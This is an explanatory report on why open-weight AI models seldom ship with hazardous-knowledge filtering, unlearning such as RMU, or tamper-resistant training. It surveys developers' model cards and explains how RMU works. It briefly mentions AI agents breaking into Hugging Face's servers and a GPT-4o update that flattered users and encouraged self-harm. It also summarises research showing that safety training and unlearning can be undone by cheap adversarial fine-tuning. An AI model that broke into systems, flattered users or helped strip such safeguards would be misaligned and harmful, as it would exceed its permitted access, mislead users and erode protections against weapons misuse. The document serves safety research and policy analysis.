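# Why open-weight AI models rarely ship with hazardous-knowledge removal or tamper-resistant safeguards

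## Open weights, tampering and the four explanations

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. These parameters, or weights, are billions of numbers set during training, and they contain what the model knows. DeepSeek's R1, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Moonshot's Kimi K3 are open-weight models. Claude is a closed-weight model, which means Anthropic keeps the weights to itself and customers send requests to a system the company oversees.

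Language models learn from very large amounts of text, some of which would help a person build a weapon. Much of that same text also helps people make vaccines or secure computer networks, so specialists call the knowledge dual-use. Researchers have published three kinds of method for keeping hazardous knowledge out of models that anyone can download. A developer can filter the training data, try to remove the knowledge from a finished model, or train the model so that later modification doesn't restore it. Few developers of major open-weight models report doing any of this. The methods may be immature, cost too much, or damage capabilities that people want, or developers may have little incentive to use them.

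### What publication takes away

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can protect the model with defences outside the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews these defences and finds that most stop working once the weights are published.

Content filters are the clearest example of a safeguard that users can remove. A filter is a separate program that checks the model's inputs and outputs and blocks what looks dangerous. A developer can ship one with the weights, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave it out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says such filters still have some use against accidents and unsophisticated users.

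Developers also lose the ability to monitor use when other people run open-weight models on their own hardware. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and said that it had banned and reported accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that the company could discover this partly because Claude runs on a system it controls.

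A developer also cannot take back a published model. After outside evaluators found that OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI reverted to the old version. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Halting downloads can slow a model's spread, as the UK institute notes, but copies already downloaded keep working.

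Finally, users can tamper with the model, which means altering its weights or internal activations after release, for example by training it further. Most people who do this have ordinary reasons, such as adapting the model to their own field, which is one of the main attractions of open weights. But others use adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training meant to restore behaviour or knowledge that the developer tried to remove. According to Casper and colleagues, people have tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

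A safeguard on an open-weight model has to sit inside the weights, where enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard. Tamper resistance is therefore a matter of how much fine-tuning or other modification a safeguard withstands before the removed capability returns. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) similarly defines a tamper-resistant safeguard as one that takes substantial resources to remove.

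### Refusing and not knowing

Developers train most released chat models to refuse harmful requests, and this safeguard is in the models' weights. It protects little because of how developers build a model.

A model acquires most of its core knowledge in pretraining, where it learns to predict text across trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). In post-training, which comes afterwards and is far smaller, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, answer in a certain manner and refuse some requests. Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples, whether by the developer before release or by a user later. All training proceeds in steps, each of which updates the weights once on one batch of examples. Researchers usually state a safeguard's durability as a number of steps.

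Refusal training is part of post-training. The developer rewards or demonstrates refusals until the model reliably produces them. This changes how the model answers but isn't aimed at removing the facts it withholds. An attacker who wants those facts from an open-weight model therefore only has to undo the refusals, not teach the model biology.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects several findings on how little data or money it can take to weaken or undo safety training. Qi and colleagues weakened it with a few adversarial examples, and found that even harmless training data could weaken it. Yang and colleagues needed roughly a hundred examples. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, then a large open model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Closed models can be vulnerable too, since some companies let customers fine-tune them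 through an interface. Zhan and colleagues removed protections that way, but with a closed model the company can withdraw the service.

Those experiments used models that are now old. In 2026 RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, tested a few open-weight models for biosecurity risk. Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, reported that their capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost", within reach of many capable actors. She cautioned that getting information out of a model is only one small step towards a biological attack, since the attacker would still have to obtain materials, then build, test and release an agent. The finding shows that refusals do little to stop a determined person from getting information out of a capable open model, but not how much that information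 would help them carry out an attack.

Easy tampering matters little if a model is weak, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the proprietary frontier. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK institute measured a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Few in the industry propose to stop publishing weights. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open models, arguing that they widen access and help defenders. Many users will never try to strip a safeguard because they lack the skill or a reason to, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies highly motivated malicious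 actors as the concern. Because refusals don't stop these actors, there is a case for methods that target the hazardous knowledge itself.

### Three places to intervene

Pretraining data filtering happens earliest. The developer removes documents on hazardous topics from the corpus before training, so the model never learns the material. An attacker then has to find suitable texts and train the model on them. Filtering is simple in concept but hard to do well, because the corpus spans many languages, while filters miss some hazardous documents and remove some harmless ones. The developer may not discover that a filter was bad until the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again.

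Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows particular knowledge it has learned. It typically uses two collections of text, a forget set and a retain set. Training pushes the model away from its normal responses on the forget set and keeps its behavior the same on the retain set. Researchers often check the result with WMDP, a public multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Its questions test proxy knowledge, meaning publishable knowledge that tends to go with a hazardous capability, because questions on the hazardous knowledge itself would be unsafe to publish. A lower score is therefore weak evidence of removal by itself. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions that it doesn't demonstrate complete or robust removal. An unlearned model may well be closer to withholding the knowledge than to lacking it.

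Tamper-resistant training, which also comes after pretraining, tries to close that gap. The developer fine-tunes the model to recover the removed knowledge, as an attacker would, and then adjusts the original weights so that such fine-tuning recovers less. One weakness is that developers can train only against attacks they have thought of, and Casper and colleagues observe that existing methods each cover a narrow class of attacks.

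### Four explanations and what each predicts

If the methods are immature, they should fail when outsiders retest them, and training-based methods generally have. Papers that propose a defence often report that it holds against thousands or tens of thousands of adversarial training examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best result Casper and colleagues could find was resistance to several hundred training steps, and state-of-the-art fine-tuning and unlearning methods have failed within dozens. (Each step uses a whole batch of examples, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.) A developer who reads that literature can reasonably decide not to use the methods. This explanation would weaken if some method survived hostile retesting and developers still didn't use it.

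If cost is the main reason these safeguards are rare, the developers with the most money should adopt them first, and cheap methods should spread before expensive ones. Filtering seems to add little to the computing bill. O'Brien and colleagues built a pipeline that used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, although it also discarded many harmless documents. The costs of staff time and a possible spoiled training run are harder to estimate and may be larger. But if a modestly funded research group filters its data while the richest laboratories do not, cost can't be the main obstacle for those laboratories.

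If developers hold back from removing hazardous knowledge because they worry about damaging useful capabilities, we would expect them to be more willing to remove it in subjects where the two separate cleanly than where they overlap. They overlap in computer security, for example, because attackers and defenders study the same flaws. Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open-weight AI, had a mild form of this problem in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, its staff turned to open-weight models to help investigate, because the guardrails on advanced closed models had misclassified the forensic work as an attack. The guardrails only blocked the use of knowledge that the closed models still had. If that knowledge had been removed from the open models, switching to them would not have helped.

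The least flattering explanation is that developers have little incentive to add safeguards. A developer pays for a safeguard and bears any loss in benchmark scores, while the harm it prevents would fall mostly on other people. If weak incentives are the deciding factor, we would expect even inexpensive, effective safeguards to go unused. There is indirect evidence from testing. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) compared 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026 against their own proposals for evaluating such models. One family met all four criteria they applied, and a majority met none. Developers can test a model's risks without waiting for mature safeguards, so neglect on this scale is hard to explain by the immaturity of safeguards, though cost or the lack of an agreed standard could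 still explain it.

Several of these explanations could easily be true at once, and one can contribute to another. For instance, methods stay immature if no large developer has a reason to fund improvements. The most useful cases for telling the explanations apart are those where they predict different outcomes, such as an inexpensive method that does well in independent tests, in a subject where hazardous knowledge separates cleanly from harmless knowledge.

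### Two rival readings

All four explanations depend on the methods being rare, but they may only be rarely reported. The UK AI Security Institute notes that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have each mentioned looking into filtering some harmful content from pretraining data, but the details and effectiveness of their methods remain private. Model cards, the documents in which developers describe a released model and its safeguards, often omit how much data the developer filtered. Developers also commonly block websites known for adult or toxic material, which may remove some hazardous text even if no one considers it a weapons safeguard. If filtering is underreported, fuller disclosure should reveal more of it, and outsiders who test the published weights should sometimes find a model that performs unusually poorly on one hazardous topic but well on closely related science. An accidental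 gap in the training data would produce much the same test results, so they would be suggestive at best.

The other rival explanation is that the methods are rare because developers doubt they would reduce harm much. There are decent grounds for that doubt. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model ignorant of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. Tamper resistance may also offer less protection than the term suggests, since Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, though they leave open whether finding the right training data would slow an attacker more. And a safeguard on one model achieves little if an equally capable model is available without it. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes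 a related test. The company fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and found that the result still fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" threshold for biological risk.

Developers who reason this way would measure what their model adds to the risk, publish it without knowledge removal if it adds little, and add the safeguards once a model crosses a threshold that worries them. Guerra told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology, though it was advancing very fast. A partial barrier can still be worth having when there are others behind it. Guerra doubts that developers will ever achieve real tamper resistance, but the layered strategy that RAND (2026) published in August, with her as lead author, includes safeguards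 for open models among its nine interventions.

The doubt also depends on how good the models are, which is changing. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the transcripts of a 2025 trial in which AI models had failed to make novices better at laboratory work. The mid-2025 models had frequently given wrong advice, including recommending the wrong DNA fragments, whereas a 2026 model recommended the right ones. The trial is therefore weak evidence that hands-on skill is the barrier and that a model's knowledge hardly matters. A safeguard that removed such knowledge would have made little difference to a novice in 2025 but would make more now.

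## What developers of widely used open models report

Outsiders can rarely inspect a company's training data, so most of the evidence on whether developers use these methods comes from what they write about their own models. Casper and colleagues systematically reviewed the technical reports and model cards of popular open-weight models, and recorded how much each developer had written about safeguards that can still work once the weights are public.

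### The 2025 survey

The survey's language models were chosen by popularity, using Hugging Face's download statistics as of 15 October 2025. Among organisations that had released a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others adapt) that year, the survey took the ten with the most all-time downloads and included the most downloaded model from each. The ten were Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, OpenAI's gpt-oss, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano, IBM's Granite-3.3, Microsoft's Phi-4, LG's EXAONE-Deep, Z.ai's GLM-4.5, and GSAI-ML's Llada-8B. If several sizes of a model shared one set of documents, the family counted once. Each organisation's model has equal weight regardless of its downloads, so the survey is a sample of developers rather than of downloads.

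For each model they looked for five things:

- safe data curation, which means selecting or filtering training data for safety reasons
- tamper-resistant training
- tampering evaluations, in which someone modifies the model and then tests what it will do
- staged deployment, where the developer gives limited access before publishing all the weights
- model provenance, meaning techniques such as watermarks that help outsiders identify a model later and work out what has happened to it since release

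They graded each by length: no mention, one to three sentences, a paragraph, or a dedicated section or paper.

Six of the ten developers mentioned safety-related data curation. IBM wrote a section on it. OpenAI, NVIDIA and Microsoft each wrote a paragraph, and Alibaba and Google each wrote one to three sentences. The documents for DeepSeek-R1, EXAONE-Deep, Llada-8B and GLM-4.5 did not mention it. None of the ten developers mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged deployment or provenance. Only OpenAI reported tampering evaluations, in a separate paper on gpt-oss.

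Casper and colleagues also graded six image and video models that earlier researchers had identified as common tools for making deepfakes. Black Forest Labs (for FLUX) and Alibaba (for Wan2.x) wrote one to three sentences about safe data curation. The remaining cells for these six models are blank. That's a poor record in an area where people are already being harmed, but these models were chosen because they are misused, so they probably look worse than image models in general.

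### What a blank cell can mean

The grades measure how much a developer wrote. Casper and colleagues did not judge the substance of what they found, so a paragraph about an ineffective filter would get a better grade than one sentence about an effective one. They also state that "no mention" does not imply that the developer did nothing.

The six mentions of data curation also cover different stages of training. Some concern examples used in post-training, or in the "mid-training" phase that some developers put before it. By then the model has already learned from its pretraining data, so choosing these examples carefully can't keep that knowledge out of the model. At most six developers therefore reported filtering their pretraining data for safety, and far fewer may have reported filtering out weapons knowledge.

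The survey left out safeguards outside the weights, and some of these developers have put real work into those. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA each publish companion models that screen inputs and outputs (Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian and NemoGuard). A business that builds a customer service bot on an open model has an obvious use for such a filter, but much less use for a model that resists retraining by strangers. The companion models fit better with companies building the safeguards their users ask for than with complete indifference to safety.

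Casper and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the blanks: developers may not use the techniques much, they may use them without documenting it, or effective versions may not exist yet. I don't think the same explanation has to apply to every column.

 

For tamper-resistant training, the lack of effective methods is enough of an explanation. Outside testers have undone the existing methods so quickly that a developer would have little to advertise. In the November talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) said of this line of research, which includes his own, that "it hasn't been going so well".

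The lack of tampering evaluations is harder to excuse on those grounds, since a developer doesn't need a durable defence to run one. Casper and colleagues point out that the field has no standard procedure and that results depend heavily on the tester's choice of data and settings, so a company could reasonably be unsure which attacks to run. But it could still run one and publish the result, as OpenAI did.

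At least one developer with a blank for data curation does filter its data. The survey has "no mention" for DeepSeek-R1, and the R1 paper doesn't mention filtering. But in a separate document about its training methods, DeepSeek says that it uses filters to remove "hate speech, pornography, violence, spam, or potential infringement" from its pretraining data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of a university project that scores developers on disclosure, treats this document as describing the data behind V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1. The report also notes that DeepSeek doesn't fully explain what data it used to turn V3 into R1.

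Alibaba's data filtering is harder to check. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* scores the company zero for disclosing how it acquired Qwen3's data. Alibaba describes a corpus of 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and lists broad kinds of content, such as books, code and synthetic text. Without knowing where the text came from, outsiders are unlikely to be able to tell what Alibaba removed.

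Casper and colleagues think that companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open models, and perhaps little incentive to be transparent about how they manage the risks. DeepSeek's disclosure fits that view, because it came as Beijing was stepping up its oversight of the industry, according to the South China Morning Post. One case can't show that regulation caused the disclosure, but it suggests that some of the missing information exists and that companies can publish it when they have a reason to.

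### Offensive text and dangerous text

DeepSeek does not list weapons-related content among the material it filters. This omission is common among developers, and it is easy to miss when a survey puts all safety-related curation in one column.

General safety filtering removes text that is offensive, illegal to possess, private or of poor quality, while hazardous-knowledge filtering removes text that would help someone build a weapon. Both use automatic tests to remove documents from the corpus, but the tests catch different documents. A filter can recognise a page of racial abuse by its vocabulary, and often by the website it came from. A paper on how a virus evades the immune system is politely worded, carefully edited and published in a respectable journal, so a toxicity filter will pass it, and a quality filter, which favours well-written and informative text, will make it more likely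 to stay in.

General filtering also does little for tamper resistance. From the studies available, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out an entire domain of science or engineering can make a safeguard more durable, but filtering for simpler tendencies such as toxicity does not. Filtering out a niche scientific topic doesn't seem to work either. The likely reason is how much an attacker has to put back. A model trained without abusive text can still use the language, so an attacker can make it abusive with some examples, but would have to teach a whole subject to a model trained without virology.

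In his talk, Casper said that data curation had improved tamper resistance about tenfold over earlier post-training methods. He was describing a model whose developers had removed text related to biological hazards from its training data. A company that filters out only pornography and spam can't claim the same benefit, even though it could also truthfully write "we filtered our training data for safety".

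Of the six developers mentioned in the survey, OpenAI filtered the data for gpt-oss to remove hazardous knowledge. The survey doesn't classify the other five by what they removed.

### Three releases from 2026

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Google have published newer models since the survey. The table applies the survey's questions to those models' documents, with a separate column for each of the two kinds of filtering.

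| Release | Survey's curation grade for the 2025 model | General filtering | Filtering of weapons knowledge | Tamper-resistant training or tampering tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B (Alibaba) | Qwen3: one to three sentences | None in the model card | None in the model card | None in the model card |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek-R1: no mention | Auto-generated and templated web text; the company's separate disclosure adds hate speech, pornography, violence and spam | Not named in the account of V4's data or in the disclosure | No section on either in the technical report |
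| Gemma 4 (Google) | Gemma 3: one to three sentences | Child sexual abuse material, personal data, and content that fails company policy on quality and safety | Not named, though the policy might cover some of it | Safety tests without external filters; no tampering tests in the model card's evaluation section |

The Qwen3.8 entry has the least information. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, calls this its most capable open generation so far, and the flagship's model card lists results on 31 benchmarks, with twenty notes on how the team obtained them. None of the benchmarks measures misuse or tampering, and the card doesn't describe what the team filtered from the training data. This doesn't show that Alibaba has stopped filtering, because the survey's grade for Qwen3 was based on a technical report, and a model card is shorter and more practical. Still, people who go to download the weights see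 the card, which has no information about hazardous knowledge.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes only one filter for web text, which removes auto-generated and templated pages. Its stated purpose is to lower the risk of "model collapse", a loss of quality that can occur when models train on other models' output. V4's corpus extends V3's, and DeepSeek largely kept V3's processing steps, so the filters described in the company's separate disclosure probably apply to V4 too.

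In the same report, DeepSeek says it placed particular emphasis on long documents, giving priority to scientific papers and technical reports. It also reports large gains in factual recall. The larger V4 base model scored 55.2 on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, against 28.3 for the V3.2 base model. A company that competes on its models' factual recall has reason to be wary of removing scientific text. But a filter for one narrow part of biology would hardly change a general recall score, so this explains why a developer would want scientific text better than it explains why one might not add a weapons filter.

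Computing cost looks like a weaker explanation in light of *DeepSeek-V4*. DeepSeek redesigned how information passes between the model's layers, accepting a 6.7% increase in running time for the affected stage of training. Another measure, against sudden instability, slowed training by about 20% while active, though DeepSeek used it only when needed. By comparison, O'Brien and colleagues' filtering pipeline added less than 1% to the computing used. These percentages measure different things, and filtering DeepSeek's corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens would bring its own problems. But the company is clearly willing to use extra computing when it expects a better model, and it already filters its pretraining data. To remove hazardous text, it would also need a good classifier and a willingness to lose any harmless science the classifier removes by mistake.

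Google gives more detail. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* lists three kinds of filtering. The company removed child sexual abuse material at several stages, "certain personal information and other sensitive data", and content that did not meet its quality and safety policies. In the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google says the sensitive-data filter is meant to guard against privacy violations, which suggests that "sensitive data" does not refer to pathogen research.

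The policy filter is more ambiguous. Google's safety policies are meant to stop its models from, among other things, "instructing in activities that could cause real-world harm". A filter that followed the policy closely might remove step-by-step weapon recipes, but it would have no obvious reason to remove the textbooks and papers from which a model could learn the underlying biology. A fair entry for Gemma 4 is therefore "not named", which is a weaker claim than "no".

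Google also ran its safety tests without external filters. This is the right choice for an open model, but it isn't a tampering evaluation, because the model's own refusals were still in place. Google publishes a pretrained version of Gemma 4 that has had no refusal training, so the main safeguard in that version is the filtering of the pretraining data. In the technical report, Google says "We balance development speed with targeted safety testing" and cites its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for severe risks.

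The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model in neither the survey nor the table, shows the same division. Beam's developers removed sexual content and personal data from the pretraining corpus, and write that future filtering will include "tailored proactive detection for individual harms". They evidently regard detecting specific harms as a separate task that they haven't done yet.

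In the documents in the table, none of the three developers names weapons knowledge among the material it filtered out. Their models are among the most downloaded, but three releases are too few to represent the whole industry.

### Whether the methods came in time

Some developers may not report using hazardous-knowledge removal or tamper-resistant safeguards because they released their models before anyone had published the methods. They would have had to invent the methods themselves.

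Unlearning and tamper-resistant training both work on a model that has finished pretraining, so a developer can decide to use them fairly late. Li and colleagues published RMU, an unlearning method, in March 2024, and Tamirisa and colleagues published TAR, a form of tamper-resistant training, that August. Of the language models in the survey, Phi-4 came out soonest after TAR. Microsoft announced it about four months later, in December 2024, and put the weights on Hugging Face in January 2025. All ten developers could therefore have tried either method, as could the developers of 2026 releases such as Meta's Muse Glimmer, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

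Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that safeguards designed to withstand tampering could fail under it. A team preparing a release in spring 2025 would have found this criticism in the same search as the methods themselves. Doubts about whether these two methods work therefore explain a good deal of why developers didn't use them, and lack of time explains very little.

Developers have to filter data much earlier, before pretraining begins. O'Brien and colleagues published their study in August 2025, the same month Anthropic described its own filtering experiments. The survey's cut-off came only two months later, so no model in it could have used either method from the start of pretraining. We therefore can't tell from the survey whether developers looked at this evidence and ignored it.

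The 2026 releases are harder to judge because none of the three developers says when pretraining began. Google DeepMind gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemma 4's pretraining data, and Google (2026) states in a summary of training data for the EU that the family entered the European market in April 2026. Google therefore had fifteen months to prepare the corpus, pretrain several sizes of model, post-train them and test them. Pretraining may well have been under way by August 2025, in which case Google would have had to start again to use the published results.

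DeepSeek-V4 probably started later. DeepSeek capped certain internal values throughout training to keep it stable, and it credits the technique to a 2025 OpenAI publication, most likely the gpt-oss documentation released that August. If DeepSeek learned the technique there, V4's pretraining began no earlier than August 2025, when the filtering studies were available or about to be. DeepSeek could have used them, but it would have had to act quickly on very new research and run any weapons filter over the text it inherited from V3 as well as over new material.

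Qwen3.8 had the most time to respond to the filtering studies. Qwen says it released the flagship's open weights on 12 August 2026, a year after the studies, and a smaller 27-billion-parameter version two days later. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) also lists Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, dated 24 August. A year was probably enough time, but if the gap between data cutoff and release was as long as Gemma 4's, Qwen3.8's cutoff would fall in May 2025, and pretraining could have begun before the studies came out.

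Given these dates, a developer can be excused for not following a published, tested method, but less so for not trying at all. Researchers had discussed filtering harmful material from training data for years, and OpenAI had filtered the data for gpt-oss before O'Brien and colleagues published. A large developer that wanted a weapons filter in early 2025 would have had to design and test one itself, at some expense and with no guarantee that it would work. A developer that begins pretraining now can start from published results.

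## Unlearning weapons knowledge after training: RMU

Attempts to unlearn weapons knowledge began in March 2024, when *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and a method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), for lowering a model's score on it.

### A test that is safe to publish

Governments and AI companies were already testing models for hazardous knowledge, but they kept their tests private, so outside researchers had no common way to check whether a removal method worked. The WMDP benchmark could be public because it tests related knowledge as a proxy for the hazardous knowledge itself.

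The benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four options, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Academics and technical consultants first worked out how a model might help an attacker at each stage of making and using a weapon, then wrote questions on knowledge close to what the attacker would need. In biology, for example, published research on making existing pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to designing new ones. A cyberweapon has several components, so a question can cover one of them without describing the whole weapon. In chemistry, where a single topic can range from harmless to very dangerous, the writers chose questions near the boundary.

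At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. For biology and chemistry, two more experts looked specifically for sensitive information, and lawyers helped check the benchmark against US export controls.

The screening removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and Li and colleagues kept them as a private test. Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public score tracks more dangerous knowledge, though it comes from one small model and one unlearning method.

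A WMDP score measures only whether a model picks the right multiple-choice answer. Many of the biology questions draw on open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a model may have memorised an answer without understanding it. Li and colleagues warn that relying on WMDP alone could give a false sense of safety.

### How RMU works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. RMU fine-tunes the model so that these activations become useless to later layers when the text is about a hazardous topic and stay the same otherwise.

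The biology forget set consists of the scientific papers that the WMDP-Bio questions are based on. The cybersecurity forget set consists of passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. RMU never trains on the questions, because the aim is to remove knowledge of a whole subject using limited samples of it. The retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

Training starts with two copies of the model. One stays frozen as a reference while RMU updates the other. For a passage from the forget set, RMU pushes the updated model's activations at a chosen layer towards a fixed random vector:

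$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right]$$

For a passage from the retain set, it pulls the activations back towards those of the frozen copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

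Training minimises the weighted sum of the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $D_{\text{forget}}$ and $D_{\text{retain}}$ are the forget set and the retain set, $x_f$ and $x_r$ are passages from them, and $L_f$ and $L_r$ are the passages' lengths in tokens. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over passages.
- $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ and $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ are the activations of the two copies at the chosen layer for token $t$.
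- $\mathbf{u}$ is a random vector of length 1, which RMU draws once and keeps throughout training. The number $c$ sets how large the target activations are.
- $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2^2$ is the squared distance between two vectors.
- $\alpha$ sets how much weight preserving the old behaviour gets against disrupting the hazardous topic.

RMU steers activations toward a random target. An earlier version of the method used a direction meant to resemble a novice's understanding of the subject, but when Li and colleagues tested its parts separately, they found that it worked because it made the activations larger, not because of the direction. Larger activations seem to be hard for later layers to process. RMU therefore disrupts the model's processing whenever the topic comes up, rather than finding where a fact is stored and erasing it.

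RMU also takes little compute. It changes weights in only three layers, and Li and colleagues tried between 150 and 500 updates, a tiny amount of training compared with a pretraining run over trillions of tokens. Compute therefore can't be what stops a large developer from using it. Getting it to work on an unfamiliar model may take more effort. *Compared to What?* (2026) reports three failed attempts on GPT-2, a small older model. In one of them, nearly all of the change went into the first token's activations, and the model still answered every forget-set question correctly. A later configuration also fell short on GPT-2 but worked on a Qwen3 model.

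### The scores, and what else was lost

Li and colleagues ran RMU on three open models and measured the side effects with two general tests, MMLU (a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects) and MT-Bench (a rating of a model's conversation). Guessing would score 25% on WMDP and MMLU.

| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, before | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% | 7.33 |
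| Zephyr-7B, after | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% | 7.10 |
| Yi-34B, before | 75.3% | 49.7% | 72.6% | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B, after | 30.7% | 29.0% | 70.6% | 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, before | 74.8% | 52.0% | 68.2% | 8.30 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, after | 34.0% | 30.8% | 67.1% | 8.17 |

RMU lowered scores on hazardous knowledge most of the way to chance, while MMLU scores fell by at most two points. This was a large improvement on earlier methods. Of the three in the comparison, the one that lowered Zephyr's biology score the most reduced it only to 43.8%, and also cut its MT-Bench score from 7.33 to 1.43.

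The damage was uneven across subjects, though, which the MMLU average doesn't show. Scores on college biology and college computer science changed little, but scores on virology and computer security dropped sharply, even though these are introductory exam questions. Because the retain set was made up of Wikipedia articles, RMU had little information for distinguishing harmless virology from hazardous virology. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts for this purpose, but RMU worked better with a retain set unlike the forget set, since training on similar text risked teaching the model the removed material again.

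RMU also damaged related knowledge when it was used on subjects other than weapons. Removing law from Zephyr-7B lowered the model's score on jurisprudence, which was meant to be kept, from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing economics lowered its econometrics score much less, from 45.6% to 41.2%.

RMU's inventors chose not to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities. This is fairly direct support for the idea that developers hold back to protect useful capabilities. The inventors also thought biology was a better candidate for removal than cybersecurity, since some hazardous biology knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, has little defensive use, whereas most cybersecurity knowledge is useful to both attackers and defenders. A developer that cares about virologists or security staff among its users would have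 reason to hesitate over RMU, even if it worked perfectly against attackers.

### Hidden or gone

RMU looked robust in its first tests. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the unlearned models' activations, and the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would extract an answer from Yi-34B. The search succeeded in under 50 steps against the original model but was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours against the RMU version, though they tried only one question from each subject.

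Neither test changed the model's weights. After further training on the cybersecurity forget set, an unlearned model's WMDP-Cyber score recovered. "The WMDP Benchmark" reports this in an appendix and concludes that "RMU does not mitigate risks from open-source models". It also acknowledges that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it, since the method changes only three layers.

That experiment doesn't show whether the model recovered the knowledge or learned it again from scratch, because the forget set contains the material the model was supposed to have lost. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to tell the two apart. They made a model unlearn facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, then trained it on some of those facts and tested it on the rest. This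 training can't teach the model the remaining facts, so if it can answer questions about them again, the answers must have been in its weights all along.

The unlearned knowledge mostly came back. With RMU and two other methods, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model achieved after the same further training. Guessing among four options would also give a ratio well above zero, so 88% recovery doesn't mean that 12% of the knowledge was gone. The result held for historical dates, academic subjects and a version of WMDP from which Deeb and Roger had removed overlapping questions. Deeb and Roger also tested the Zephyr model that Li and colleagues had released, in case their own version of RMU was at fault, and it too regained most of its lost accuracy.

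Stronger unlearning didn't help. On the historical dates, even after RMU had been strengthened until the model's accuracy on material it was meant to keep fell to 25%, further training recovered much of what it was meant to forget. This suggests that protecting other capabilities isn't the only reason RMU fails.

Artificial tests can make some methods look better than they are. Deeb and Roger also taught a model invented birthdays and then tried to make it unlearn them. For the two methods other than RMU, the recovery ratio was below 35%, far lower than for facts from pretraining. A developer relying on such a test could easily conclude that the knowledge was gone. But weapons knowledge comes from pretraining, and none of the three methods did well at removing facts learned there.

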